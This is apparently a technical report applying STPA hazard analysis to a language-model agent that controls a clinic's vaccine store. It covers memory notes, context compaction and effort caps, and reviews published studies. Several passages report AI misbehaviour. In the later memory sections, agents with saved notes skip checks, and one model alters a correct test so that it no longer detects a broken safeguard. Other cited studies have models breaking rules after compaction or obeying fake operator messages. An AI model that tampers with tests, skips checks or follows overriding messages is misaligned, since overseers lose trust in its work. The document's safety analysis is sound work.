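| Provided | The agent adds 14 units while the store is at 6.75 °C [H-1] | The agent raises the multiplier from 1 to 8 after an hour in which the door was open [H-1] |
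| Too early, too late or out of order | The agent first adds cooling two hours after the door opens on a store at 7 °C [H-2] | The agent lowers the multiplier from 8 only after it has responded to a warm delivery [H-1] |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The agent keeps adding 3.5 units for two hours after the store has reached 5 °C with the door shut [H-1] | Not applicable |

The last cell is empty because a change of multiplier happens at a single moment. Leveson and Thomas use the fourth type only for actions that have a duration, and they treat a discrete action that should have ended sooner as a late instruction to stop. A multiplier that stays at 8 for too long therefore belongs in the row above.

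The 14 units are unsafe whether the door is open or shut. They lower the store by 7 °C, from 6.75 °C to −0.25 °C with the door shut, or to 0.5 °C with it open. Inverting this entry gives a constraint on the agent, which the harness could enforce by capping the effort it passes to the refrigeration unit.

The coordinator is also a controller. If the store's lowest overnight temperature was −0.25 °C, not setting the stock aside is an unsafe control action linked to H-3. Switching the agent off would come too late to save the stock, because the agent can freeze the store in an hour and the coordinator checks the record only at the start of a workday. Carlucci and colleagues warn that delays in monitoring and intervention can make a valid control action ineffective, and question whether monitoring that takes 30 minutes can keep up with a fast agent.

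### A door left open for an hour

The fourth step is to explain why the agent would apply 14 units. Suppose that after a delivery the store is at 7 °C, 2 °C above target, and the driver has left the door ajar. The agent starts with an estimated gain of 1. Someone shuts the door at the end of the first hour.

| | Hour 1, door open | Hour 2, door shut |
|---|---|---|
| Degrees above 5 °C at the start | 2 | 1.75 |
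| Estimated gain | 1 | 0.125 |
| Multiplier | 1 | 8 |
| Effort | 2 | 14 |
| Change caused by cooling | −1 | −7 |
| Change caused by the door | +0.75 | 0 |
| Degrees above 5 °C at the end | 1.75 | −5.25 |
| Temperature at the end | 6.75 °C | −0.25 °C |

The cooling lowered the temperature by 1 °C in the first hour, but heat entering through the door raised it again by 0.75 °C. The agent measured a drop of only 0.25 °C from 2 units, so it inferred a gain of 0.25 / 2 = 0.125, a quarter of the true value. To lower the temperature by another 1.75 °C, it then applied 1.75 / 0.125 = 14 units. At the resulting −0.25 °C, the vaccine may lose its potency completely.

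A controller that never learned would have kept the store safe. With its multiplier still at 1, it would have applied 1.75 units in the second hour and brought the store to about 5.9 °C. Even if the door had stayed open all night, the store would have settled at 6.5 °C.

The result is also very sensitive to measurement error. If the logger had read 6.55 °C instead of 6.75 °C, a difference well within its uncertainty, the agent would have inferred a gain of 0.225 and applied about 6.9 units, which would have left the store at a safe 3.3 °C. A tester who ran this scenario only once could pass the agent by luck.

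### The fixed description leads to a door sensor

An analyst using the fixed description starts from the unsafe action, 14 units at 6.75 °C. The logger reported 6.75 °C correctly, so the fault is in how the agent used its information. In *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2024), the analyst names the belief that would explain such an action, then asks how the controller came to hold it. The controller may have started with the belief, failed to update it, updated it too late, or updated it incorrectly because of some input.

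Here, the agent came to believe, incorrectly, that the compressor is weak, because the temperature fell by only 0.25 °C and the agent had no other input to account for the missing 0.75 °C. Thomas stops asking about the controller at this boundary and asks instead why the agent received no feedback that the door was open. The obvious remedy is a door sensor.

With the sensor, the agent could revise its estimate using only hours in which the door stayed shut. It would then keep its estimate of 1 and apply 1.75 units. The store would end the second hour at about 5.9 °C if the door was shut, or 6.6 °C if it was still open.

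However, the sensor covers only one source of heat. A tray of warm vials that added 0.75 °C behind a closed door would produce the same readings, and the agent would again apply 14 units. The analyst would need a delivery record for that case, and another kind of feedback for each further disturbance. For a language model, the sensor's output is also one more line of text, and nobody can guarantee that the model will weigh it correctly.

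### The changing description leads to a limit on the rule

Under the changing description, the cause is that the multiplier jumped from 1 to 8 in an hour. An analyst who starts there asks what evidence should justify such a change, who may approve it and how far it may go. The agent made the change on the strength of one reading, and nobody had checked in advance that a multiplier of 8 was safe. (In Diemert and Weber's scheme, this is a Type III adaptation.)

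The remedy is to limit how much the rule can change. If the multiplier could at most double in an hour, it would go from 1 to 2, and the agent would apply 3.5 units. This would bring the store to 5 °C with the door shut or 5.75 °C with it open. With the door shut, the second hour's drop of 1.75 °C would also correct the estimated gain to 0.5. The limit would work equally well for the tray of warm vials, because it does not depend on the cause of the error.

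The limit makes the agent somewhat slower. If the compressor really had weakened to a gain of 0.125, the agent would need three more hours instead of one to bring the store from 6.75 °C to 5 °C. That delay is harmless here, but it might not be in a process that changes faster.

The limit also does nothing about the door. If the door stayed open, the multiplier would rise to 3.5 in the following hour, the refrigeration unit would keep working against the warm air, and nobody would get a message to close the door. A language model agent has no stored multiplier for the harness to inspect, so in practice the harness would have to limit the effort instead.

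An analyst could find both remedies under either description. Thomas tells analysts to look for solutions anywhere in the control structure, so a careful analyst who began with the false belief could still propose the limit. But analysts rarely work through every scenario. Diemert and Weber wrote only one or two loss scenarios for each unsafe control action in their examples, because there were too many possible combinations. An analyst who stops that early may miss the remedy that the other description suggests first.

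### Three scenarios peculiar to language model agents

A conventional adaptive controller could make the open-door mistake too. Three further scenarios depend on the agent's storing its experience as text.

The first begins when the agent saves its false conclusion as a note: "Compressor weak. One unit lowers the temperature by only 0.125 °C an hour." Two weeks later, a new session loads the note. The door is shut and the compressor is working normally, but a delivery has warmed the store to 7 °C. The agent applies 2 / 0.125 = 16 units and cools the store to −1 °C. Restarting the agent would not help, because the harness would load the note again.

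Under the fixed description, the agent starts with a false belief, one of the possibilities on Thomas's list. The analyst would require the agent to remeasure the gain before relying on a saved estimate. Under the changing description, the session starts with a multiplier of 8 that nobody has reviewed, so the analyst would require every session to start from a reviewed value. A limit that only compares the multiplier with its value an hour earlier would miss this scenario, because a new session has no earlier value to compare.

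In another scenario, the original instructions are to hold 5 °C, always stay between 2 and 8 °C, and use cheap electricity at night where possible. When the log fills, the harness replaces the context with a summary that keeps the target and the request about electricity but omits the range. That night, the agent adds 7 units to a store at 5 °C to build a reserve of cold for the day, and the store falls to 1.5 °C. The agent's estimate of the gain is correct throughout.

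An analyst using the fixed description would find that one of the agent's responsibilities is missing, and would have the harness insert the limits into every context. An analyst using the changing description would notice that the control law changed at compaction, with no new evidence about the store, and would require the agent to pass the same probes before and after compaction. But the probes could easily miss the loss of the limits, because the agent would respond normally to every reading until it had a reason to go below 2 °C.

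In the third scenario, the agent inherits a log from an earlier agent. Suppose the old compressor was worn out and its gain really was 0.125. The earlier agent learned to apply 16 units whenever the store reached 7 °C, which brought it down to 5 °C. The clinic then replaces the compressor and the model in the same week. The new model reads the old log, continues the pattern and applies 16 units, but the gain is now 0.5, so the store falls to −1 °C. In Menon and colleagues' investment experiments, some models carried on the behaviour in a weaker model's transcript, which makes this scenario plausible.

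A search for false beliefs could miss the problem here. The new agent may have read the maintenance record and may answer correctly when the coordinator asks about the compressor, while its actions still follow the log. Describing the agent as having a changing control law leads more directly to the problem, because the analyst asks where that law came from. But an analyst who sees only an inherited habit might overlook the new compressor, which made a sound habit dangerous.

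### The two analyses side by side

| Loss scenario | Description | What the analyst finds first | Constraint that follows | What the description tends to hide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door left open | Fixed | A false belief that the compressor is weak | The agent must have feedback on the door and must not revise its estimate while the door is open | The same error after a warm delivery |
| | Changing | A multiplier that jumped from 1 to 8 | The multiplier may at most double in an hour | The missing feedback, so the door may stay open |
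| Saved note | Fixed | A false belief at the start of the session | The agent must measure the gain again before it uses a saved estimate | The need to review a note as carefully as a new control law |
| | Changing | A starting rule that nobody reviewed | Every session must start from a reviewed multiplier | The reason the note was wrong, so the agent may write it again |
| Summary without the limits | Fixed | A missing responsibility | The harness must put the limits in every context | Other effects of the same summary on behaviour |
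| | Changing | A control law that changed at compaction | The agent must pass the same probes before and after compaction | A lost limit that affects none of the probes |
| Inherited log | Fixed | An outdated belief about the compressor | The log must record the replacement of the compressor | Copying by an agent whose beliefs are correct |
| | Changing | A control law taken from another agent | A new model must pass the probes with the old log in its context | The change in the compressor |

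The fixed description mostly produces constraints on information, while the changing description produces limits, reviews and tests. The clinic could adopt all eight measures, since none of them conflict. If it could adopt only one for the open door, the limit on the multiplier would be the better choice, because it protects the vaccine from disturbances nobody anticipated. For the lost temperature limits, the fixed description gives the better remedy, because restoring the instruction is easy and a probe may not detect that it is missing.

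### How published analyses have modelled language models

Most published applications of STPA to AI systems have not treated the language model as a controller that learns in context. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) adapted the method to AI because existing analyses examined components such as the training data or the model in isolation, and so missed hazards that arise from their interactions.

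In *Hazard Analysis for RAG-LLM Systems*, Charnetzki and Pomales (2025) studied language models that retrieve documents to answer questions, using a fictional intelligence analyst as the user. A person enters a query, the system generates an answer, and a person acts on it. The paper identifies six critical scenarios. In its example, only the user's failure to notice a poor answer rated high for both technical risk and impact on the mission.

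In the vaccine store, this arrangement would resemble a coordinator who asks the model for a recommended effort and sets it by hand. The model never receives the result of a setting, so it could not draw a false conclusion from an open door. Zafar, Carella and Mata (2025) also studied people working with language models, in safety-critical systems. They found risks in the tool's behaviour and in how people interact with it, and proposed validation practices and training for engineers.

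Other analyses treat the model as an unreliable component. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) applies a modified STPA to an app that uses a language model to recommend trails, and examines developers' changes to the model or its prompts as the control action. An analyst could treat the coordinator's edits to the vaccine store agent's instructions the same way, but this would not cover changes caused by the agent's own log.

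*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the vaccine store case because its agent acts through tools. The agent resolves clashes in a user's calendar and emails the other people affected. In the paper's example, the user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting, and the agent moves the meeting but tells colleagues why. No attacker is involved, and each tool works correctly.

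Doshi and colleagues turned the resulting requirements into rules on tool calls. One rule stops private details from reaching anyone not attending the event, and another requires an email to every attendee immediately after each change. Software outside the agent would check each call before it runs, then block it, allow it, require a further step or ask the user to confirm. The researchers tested the rules on a formal model of the system. An automated search quickly found leaks without the rules, and found none with them in the sequences of steps it covered. The researchers had not yet built the software that would enforce the rules in a running agent.

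They also observed that a tool's output usually becomes part of the model's context, where it can influence all later reasoning. Their rules constrain the action whatever the agent believes and however its control law has changed, so an analyst could derive them without predicting that influence or choosing between the two descriptions. The equivalent for the vaccine store is the ceiling on effort.

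Carlucci and colleagues made the deployed AI the controlled process, with the company's staff and monitoring systems as its controllers. One of their eight hazards is that safeguards do not match the model's actual capabilities or autonomy, and the corresponding constraint requires safeguards to keep pace with both at all times. An agent that learns in context could violate this constraint without a new model release if it learned from its log to do something the safeguards do not cover.

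A few studies treat the model as a controller. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, carried out all four steps of STPA for a language model agent inside an AI company. He drew the agent as one of several controllers, another of which controlled its memory. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, built a tool in which language models draft STPA analyses, then applied it to itself. In that analysis, the model was one controller alongside automatic checks, a voting system that compares several models' results, a gate on exporting reports, and an engineer.

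Their hazards included a change in the tool's governing principles between runs and two results from different versions of a model. The remedies were to record the model version and the principles, hold both constant, and isolate sessions. These constraints make the model resemble a fixed controller that starts each session with the same internal state. The vaccine store could match this only by giving up its saved notes, including the useful ones. Tetteh and colleagues also found that the results depended on the models doing the analysis. A strong pair of models recovered all eight of the tool's governing principles from its design, whereas a weaker pair recovered three.

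### No study has compared the two descriptions

None of these studies analysed one system both as a fixed controller and as a changing control law, and no other published study appears to have done so. Diemert and Weber came closest, since their extension of STPA adds a controller that changes the control rule. They proposed, but did not run, a trial in which one group of analysts would use ordinary STPA and another would use the extended version. The trial would have compared the numbers of unsafe control actions and loss scenarios each group found, the complexity of their control structures and the effort involved.

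Counting unsafe control actions would automatically favor the changing-law description. In the vaccine store, that description produced three more of them only because its diagram had an extra controller, and all three lead to the same two hazards. A fairer trial would run each group's proposed constraints in a simulator of the store, with disturbances the analysts had not seen, and count how often the temperature left the range.

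Such a trial would need several analysts in each group. Carlucci and colleagues expect different analysts to produce different control structures and hazards from the same sources, so a difference between two individuals could come from the analysts rather than the descriptions. The groups would also have to work separately, because an analyst who found the missing door sensor under one description would remember it when using the other.

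## Constraints on context and memory, and when to repeat the analysis

Before a clinic puts the agent in charge of its vaccine store, someone has to decide what evidence would show that the agent is safe. The evidence needed depends on whether the agent is described as having a fixed control algorithm or a changing control law.

### What a tester has to show

Under the fixed description, the agent has to be safe in every internal state it can reach. To find these states, a tester starts from the first morning and applies the update function Φ hour after hour, with every reading the store could produce. A test with an empty log covers only one of these states. The agent in the open-door case would pass that test, but one hour with the door open took it to a state in which it added 14 units.

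Nobody can test every reachable state. A logger that reads to a tenth of a degree has 61 possible readings from 2 to 8 °C, which allows about 227,000 different logs after three hours and about 7 × 10⁴² after a day, even before the agent writes any notes. Logs from ordinary days will mostly be uneventful, so it is better to simulate bad days, with open doors, warm deliveries and a stuck probe, and keep the logs that lead the agent to its most extreme efforts. Testing only hard cases would exaggerate how often an agent fails in use, so Al-Tawaha and colleagues also ran a random set of ordinary probes. Unsafe behaviour rose with history length on both sets, but was less common on the ordinary one.

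If the agent is described as having a changing control law, the tester looks for a range of control laws that are all safe, then shows that the agent never leaves that range. For example, a controller might multiply x, the number of degrees above 5 °C, by a number m. The cooling gain is 0.5, and an open door adds at most 0.75 °C an hour.

```
x_next = (1 − 0.5m)·x + heat,   with heat between 0 and 0.75
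```

If m is between 0.5 and 3.5, the bracket is between −0.75 and 0.75. The store's limits of 2 and 8 °C are x = −3 and x = 3, so a store that starts the hour within them ends it between −2.25 and 3, still within them. This assumes that the unit can cut its cooling as freely as it can raise it. The next hour is also safe with any other m in the range, so the agent may change its multiplier any number of times. The multiplier of 8 that froze the vaccine is far outside the range. If the agent moves to a law with a multiplier outside the range, someone has less than an hour to reassess it before the agent acts on it.

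### How fast a controller may change

Eslami and Yu derive a more general condition for controllers that adapt, switch between control laws and act with a delay. If nothing changes, a stable system returns to its target at some rate γ. Adaptation, delay and switching each reduce that rate, and the system is certain to settle if the rate stays above zero.

```
margin = γ − (sensitivity to adaptation × adaptation speed)
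           − (sensitivity to delay × total delay)
           − ln(jump factor) / (average time between switches)
```

The jump factor limits how much further a single switch can put the system from its target, as measured in the proof. Agents that also rewrite their goals or workflow reduce the stability margin further. Fast adaptation and slow tool calls reduce the same margin, so a controller that adapts quickly must switch less often.

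Eslami and Yu simulated a small system with γ = 0.609 and two control laws, each stable on its own. With an adaptation speed of 0.15, a delay of 0.03 seconds and 4 seconds between switches, the margin was +0.217 and the system settled. With a speed of 3.5, a delay of 0.20 seconds and 0.4 seconds between switches, the margin was −4.662 and the system diverged. These margins are far apart, so the simulations provide little evidence about how the system behaves when the margin is near zero. A positive margin is sufficient but not necessary for stability, so a system with a negative margin can still be stable.

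The condition does not transfer directly to an agent that learns through text. It requires an adaptation speed, but a new line in a log may leave the cooling unchanged or move it by 35 percentage points. It also requires the sensitivities, which Eslami and Yu acknowledge may be hard to bound for large language models. They set the ambiguity of language to zero, which rules out an agent that misreads a note. They prove that a system converges, but not that it stays within limits. A store that dips to −1 °C on its way back to 5 °C has converged, but its vaccine may be ruined. An analyst can still use the trade-off. If the clinic moves from hourly readings to one every four hours, it should also let the agent change its behaviour less.

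### Capping and resetting the context

A cap on the context reduces the number of reachable states. If the harness keeps only the last three readings and no notes, there are at most about 227,000 possible logs, however long the agent runs. But the agent then forgets older readings, so it cannot tell from its three-line log that the door has been sticking since Monday.

If the harness compacts the context at the cap instead of dropping old lines, the summary can omit the rules. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, ran coding agents on tasks long enough to force repeated compaction. Task scores for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were nearly the same whether the harness compacted at 160,000 or 380,000 tokens. One group of tasks began with three rules against cheating, such as not going online for the original program. On average, the first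 summary left out 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, although the harness had prompted the model to preserve lasting constraints. The later averages probably exaggerate how fast any one agent loses the rules, because they come mostly from the models that compacted most often, which also dropped the most rules.

Prohibitions are especially likely to be lost when context is summarized. In 44 real coding sessions, summaries dropped 6.2% of users' requirements about what to build but 36.8% of their instructions about what to leave alone. "Never go below 2 °C" is a prohibition of this kind. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) warns that an agent that loses such instructions may take actions the user explicitly forbade. Salle and colleagues could not show that lost rules caused cheating, because the cheating in their runs began before the first compaction.

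The harness can also reset the agent to a starting state that the tester has examined. This works only if the harness clears the notes along with the log, and the reset discards everything the agent has learned.

### A read-only copy of goals and limits

The harness can store a read-only copy of the limits and insert it into every context, so that they don't depend on the summary. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested this on seven models and nine rules, such as never emailing anyone outside the company. No model broke a rule that was fully visible in its context. After a compaction, the models broke the rules in 30% of episodes. When the harness reinserted the rule after each compaction, the rate returned to 0%, and the copy added only about 47 tokens. The models also completed 99% of permitted requests, so the copy did not make them overcautious.

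An agent that commits no violations in a test may still have a violation rate above zero. In Chen's larger run, the upper end of the confidence interval was 1.4%. The episodes were designed to tempt the agent, and such temptations would be rare in a normal week in the vaccine store, but this evidence is still too weak for an agent that acts 8,760 times a year.

The copy can fail when a later message, presented as coming from the operator, cancels the rule. In Chen's test, such a message raised violations from 0% to 17%. Adding a statement that nothing in the conversation could override the copy reduced the rate only to 10%. The vaccine coordinator should therefore change limits through the harness and never through a message in the agent's context. The copy ensures that the agent receives the rule, but not that it follows it. In the investment experiments described earlier, two models kept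 seeking profit after researchers had rewritten their standing instructions.

### Memory and an agent's effective goals

New beliefs may also change how an agent pursues an unchanged goal, as Herd (2025) argues in the LessWrong post *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*. Herd compares an agent that cannot learn on the job to an office worker with severe amnesia, and argues that developers therefore have strong commercial reasons to add memory. An agent with memory could then change as a child does who learns that meat comes from killing animals and becomes a vegetarian. For example, if it concluded that some AIs count as people, it would apply a rule about being honest with people very differently. Herd thinks it would be hard to block such beliefs without blocking useful ones, and proposes testing the effect in simple text environments.

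In the vaccine store, the agent might read in a leaflet that one vaccine lasts longer when frozen and save this as a fact about vaccines in general. It could then cool the store below 0 °C to protect the stock, which is the goal the clinic gave it.

The replies mostly accepted the argument but disagreed about its consequences. The commenter plex considered it one of the main reasons most current work on aligning AI systems with intended goals would fail on future systems. Herd answered that this work would stay useful because such agents are still built around a language model, but that it probably leaves a gap. Noosphere89 thought memory was probably the only obstacle left before AI could replace remote workers, and dismissed in-context learning as too weak to matter.

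Two other commenters disagreed about ChatGPT's memory. The commenter gwern thought it seemed to work by retrieving text and summarising the user, without retraining the model, and that it had not made a big impact. Raphael Roche found that ChatGPT appeared to share more of the user's values as its memory file filled up. StanislavKrym suggested that an obedient AI might reason its way to refusing orders. Herd called this one of many possible outcomes and said it was hard to predict which would occur. None of the commenters had measured the effect.

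*The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fisac and colleagues, November 2026) tested something close to Herd's claim. Users told agents to stop asking for confirmation during minor coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file, and the agents wrote notes about it. In new sessions with these notes loaded, the agents were given simulated high-stakes tasks in which a check would have revealed a problem. Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted without the check in 66 to 81% of episodes, depending on the type of task, and Claude Opus 4.7 in 35 to 58%. Without memory, both rates were below 1%. The researchers designed the scenarios to bring out harm and tested mostly Claude models. The results support the more modest part of Herd's argument, that harmless experience can change how an agent carries out its instructions. The notes changed a working habit, but it isn't clear that they changed a value.

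### Reviewing and versioning memory

The vaccine coordinator could approve each note before the agent uses it, but reading the notes will not catch every dangerous one. A model judged 599 of the notes in Liang and colleagues' study and rated 93% as broader than the user's instruction, but a note's breadth did not consistently predict how often it led to unsafe actions. Agents also overreached when they had the raw transcript of what the user had said. A reviewer should read each new note and also run the probes with it loaded.

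Software can do some of this work. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that inspects retrieved text before the agent responds. It caught 97 to 98% of the cases that led to violations, but its other scores imply that around half of its warnings were false alarms. Choosing which memories to keep also involves a tradeoff. In tests with GPT-4o, *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) found that storing an agent's refusals of harmful requests made it safer but less successful at harmless tasks.

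Versioning means saving successive copies of the memory so that the clinic can restore an earlier one. It becomes difficult when the clinic wants to remove a single error. If the coordinator deletes "the compressor is weak", a later note that the agent based on it, such as "use high effort after deliveries", stays in place. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, treats the same problem as unsolved for coding agents, where reverting a code change should also revert the memories derived from it.

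### Limits enforced outside the agent

The harness can also limit what reaches the refrigeration unit, regardless of what is in the agent's context. In the open-door case, the agent asked for 14 units when the store was at 6.75 °C and the door was shut. A harness that never passes on more than 4 would have cut that request to 4.

```
without a cap:     6.75 − 0.5 · 14 = −0.25 °C
with a cap of 4:   6.75 − 0.5 · 4  =  4.75 °C
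```

The cap works whether the analyst blames a false belief or a changed control law. It also covers the other three loss scenarios.

| Loss scenario | Temperature at the start | Units requested | Result without a cap | Result with a cap of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door left open | 6.75 °C | 14 | −0.25 °C | 4.75 °C |
| Saved note | 7 °C | 16 | −1 °C | 5 °C |
| Summary without the limits | 5 °C | 7 | 1.5 °C | 3 °C |
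| Inherited log | 7 °C | 16 | −1 °C | 5 °C |

The cap limits each hour separately, so in the third scenario the agent could add 4 units again in the next hour and take the store from 3 °C to 1 °C. The harness therefore needs a second rule that limits the agent to 2·(T − 2.5) units when the logger reads T °C, which is 1 unit at 3 °C. This rule allows for a logger error of half a degree.

Both rules depend on the cooling gain. If a technician services the unit and the gain rises from 0.5 to 1, 4 units would cool a store from 5 °C to 1 °C in an hour. A cap can also leave the store too warm. If the compressor has weakened to a gain of 0.125 and the door is open, 4 units remove 0.5 °C an hour while the door adds 0.75 °C. A store at 6.75 °C then reaches 8 °C in five hours, however much cooling the agent requests. The harness should alert the coordinator whenever it cuts a request. It also needs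 to enforce a minimum cooling effort when the store is warm, because a cap doesn't help if the agent requests too little cooling.

The clinic should decide who is responsible for these numbers, including who sets the cap and who revises it after a repair. Carlucci and colleagues found several named enforcement controls, such as sandboxes, in AI companies' public safety documents, but no named controller who writes the policies those controls enforce.

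### Adapting in context, in weights or both

Developers can also let an agent update its weights while it works. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) compared adapting the context with adapting the weights, using Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on 109 tasks in four environments. The agent worked through related tasks in sequence, and the researchers scored its performance on each task before it could learn from that task. The harness adapted the context by replaying earlier attempts, and the researchers adapted the weights by using reinforcement learning to train a small set of added weights.

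| What adapts | Average success of the best method |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 28.8% |
| Weights | 37.0% |
| Context | 49.4% |
| Both | 51.6% |

The agent in the first row starts afresh on every task, so on these tasks a full reset lowered the average by about 20 percentage points. That is also evidence against Noosphere89's view that in-context learning is too weak to matter. The 2.2-point gain from adding weight updates to context is uncertain, because the two averages have standard errors of 1.0 and 1.3 points. However, the weight updates raised the average under all four of the context-management methods tested.

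In a set of database tasks, agents that learned in context also became more likely to submit answers without running a test query, even though their success rate rose. Adding reinforcement learning restored much of the checking. Similarly, a clinic that judged its agent only by the average temperature could miss that the agent had stopped checking whether its last setting had worked.

Each weight update replaces π and requires the same tests as a new model, so notes are easier for a hazard analyst to manage. The survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) reports that research and products currently favour memories, skills and editable harnesses because people can limit, inspect and reverse changes to them.

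Code that an agent writes can also become context for its later tasks. In *SlopCodeBench* (2026), coding agents extended their own programs through a series of checkpoints. No agent passed every checkpoint of any problem. Their code was 2.3 times as verbose as the code in 473 existing Python repositories, and its structure was twice as eroded on the benchmark's measure.

Liang and colleagues found a more direct danger in letting agents keep notes. Agents first made ten legitimate repairs to outdated software tests and recorded the procedure. They then encountered correct tests that had caught a broken safeguard. With its notes, Claude Sonnet 5 altered the test in 82% of episodes so that it no longer detected the fault, compared with 3% without memory. If the vaccine store agent maintains its own cooling script, the clinic should keep the test for the 2 °C limit where the agent cannot edit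 it.

### Events that should reopen the analysis

An ordinary software update can change an agent's memory without anyone deciding to change it. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) compared the source code of coding agents and found that five kept no memory between sessions while five others did. Aider's memory is a file that the user writes, while in Cline the model writes lasting instructions for itself. A clinic that moved the same model from one harness to another could therefore end up with a controller that writes its own instructions.

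The clinic should set its threshold for drift before it sees any results. Suppose the agent started with an unsafe rate of 1%, and the clinic runs 200 probes a week and reopens the analysis if six or more of them produce unsafe actions. If the rate is still 1%, the chance of a false alarm is 1.6% each week, or a little under one false alarm a year. If the rate has risen to 5%, the chance of detecting the rise is 94% each week. Both figures assume independent probes, so real tests will be less reliable.

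A weekly test can still be too slow. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) found that harmful changes through an agent's memory can follow specific incidents, without a gradual decline. Small changes can also pass review one at a time and add up, so the clinic should repeat the whole analysis once a year even if nothing on this list has happened.

| Event | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| A new model version | All probes, with the old log and notes in the context |
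| A new harness version, including a new context limit or summary prompt | Probes before and after compaction, and a check that every context contains the limits |
| A new memory feature, or a new source that can write to memory | The control structure and every later step of STPA |
| A new tool | The control structure and the unsafe control actions |
| Six or more unsafe actions in 200 weekly probes | Tests that clear the log and the notes separately, then the loss scenarios |
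| An incident, such as a faulty probe or a reading outside 2 to 8 °C | A review of everything the agent saved afterwards, with probes |
| A repair or replacement of the refrigeration unit | The effort cap and any saved estimate of the cooling gain |
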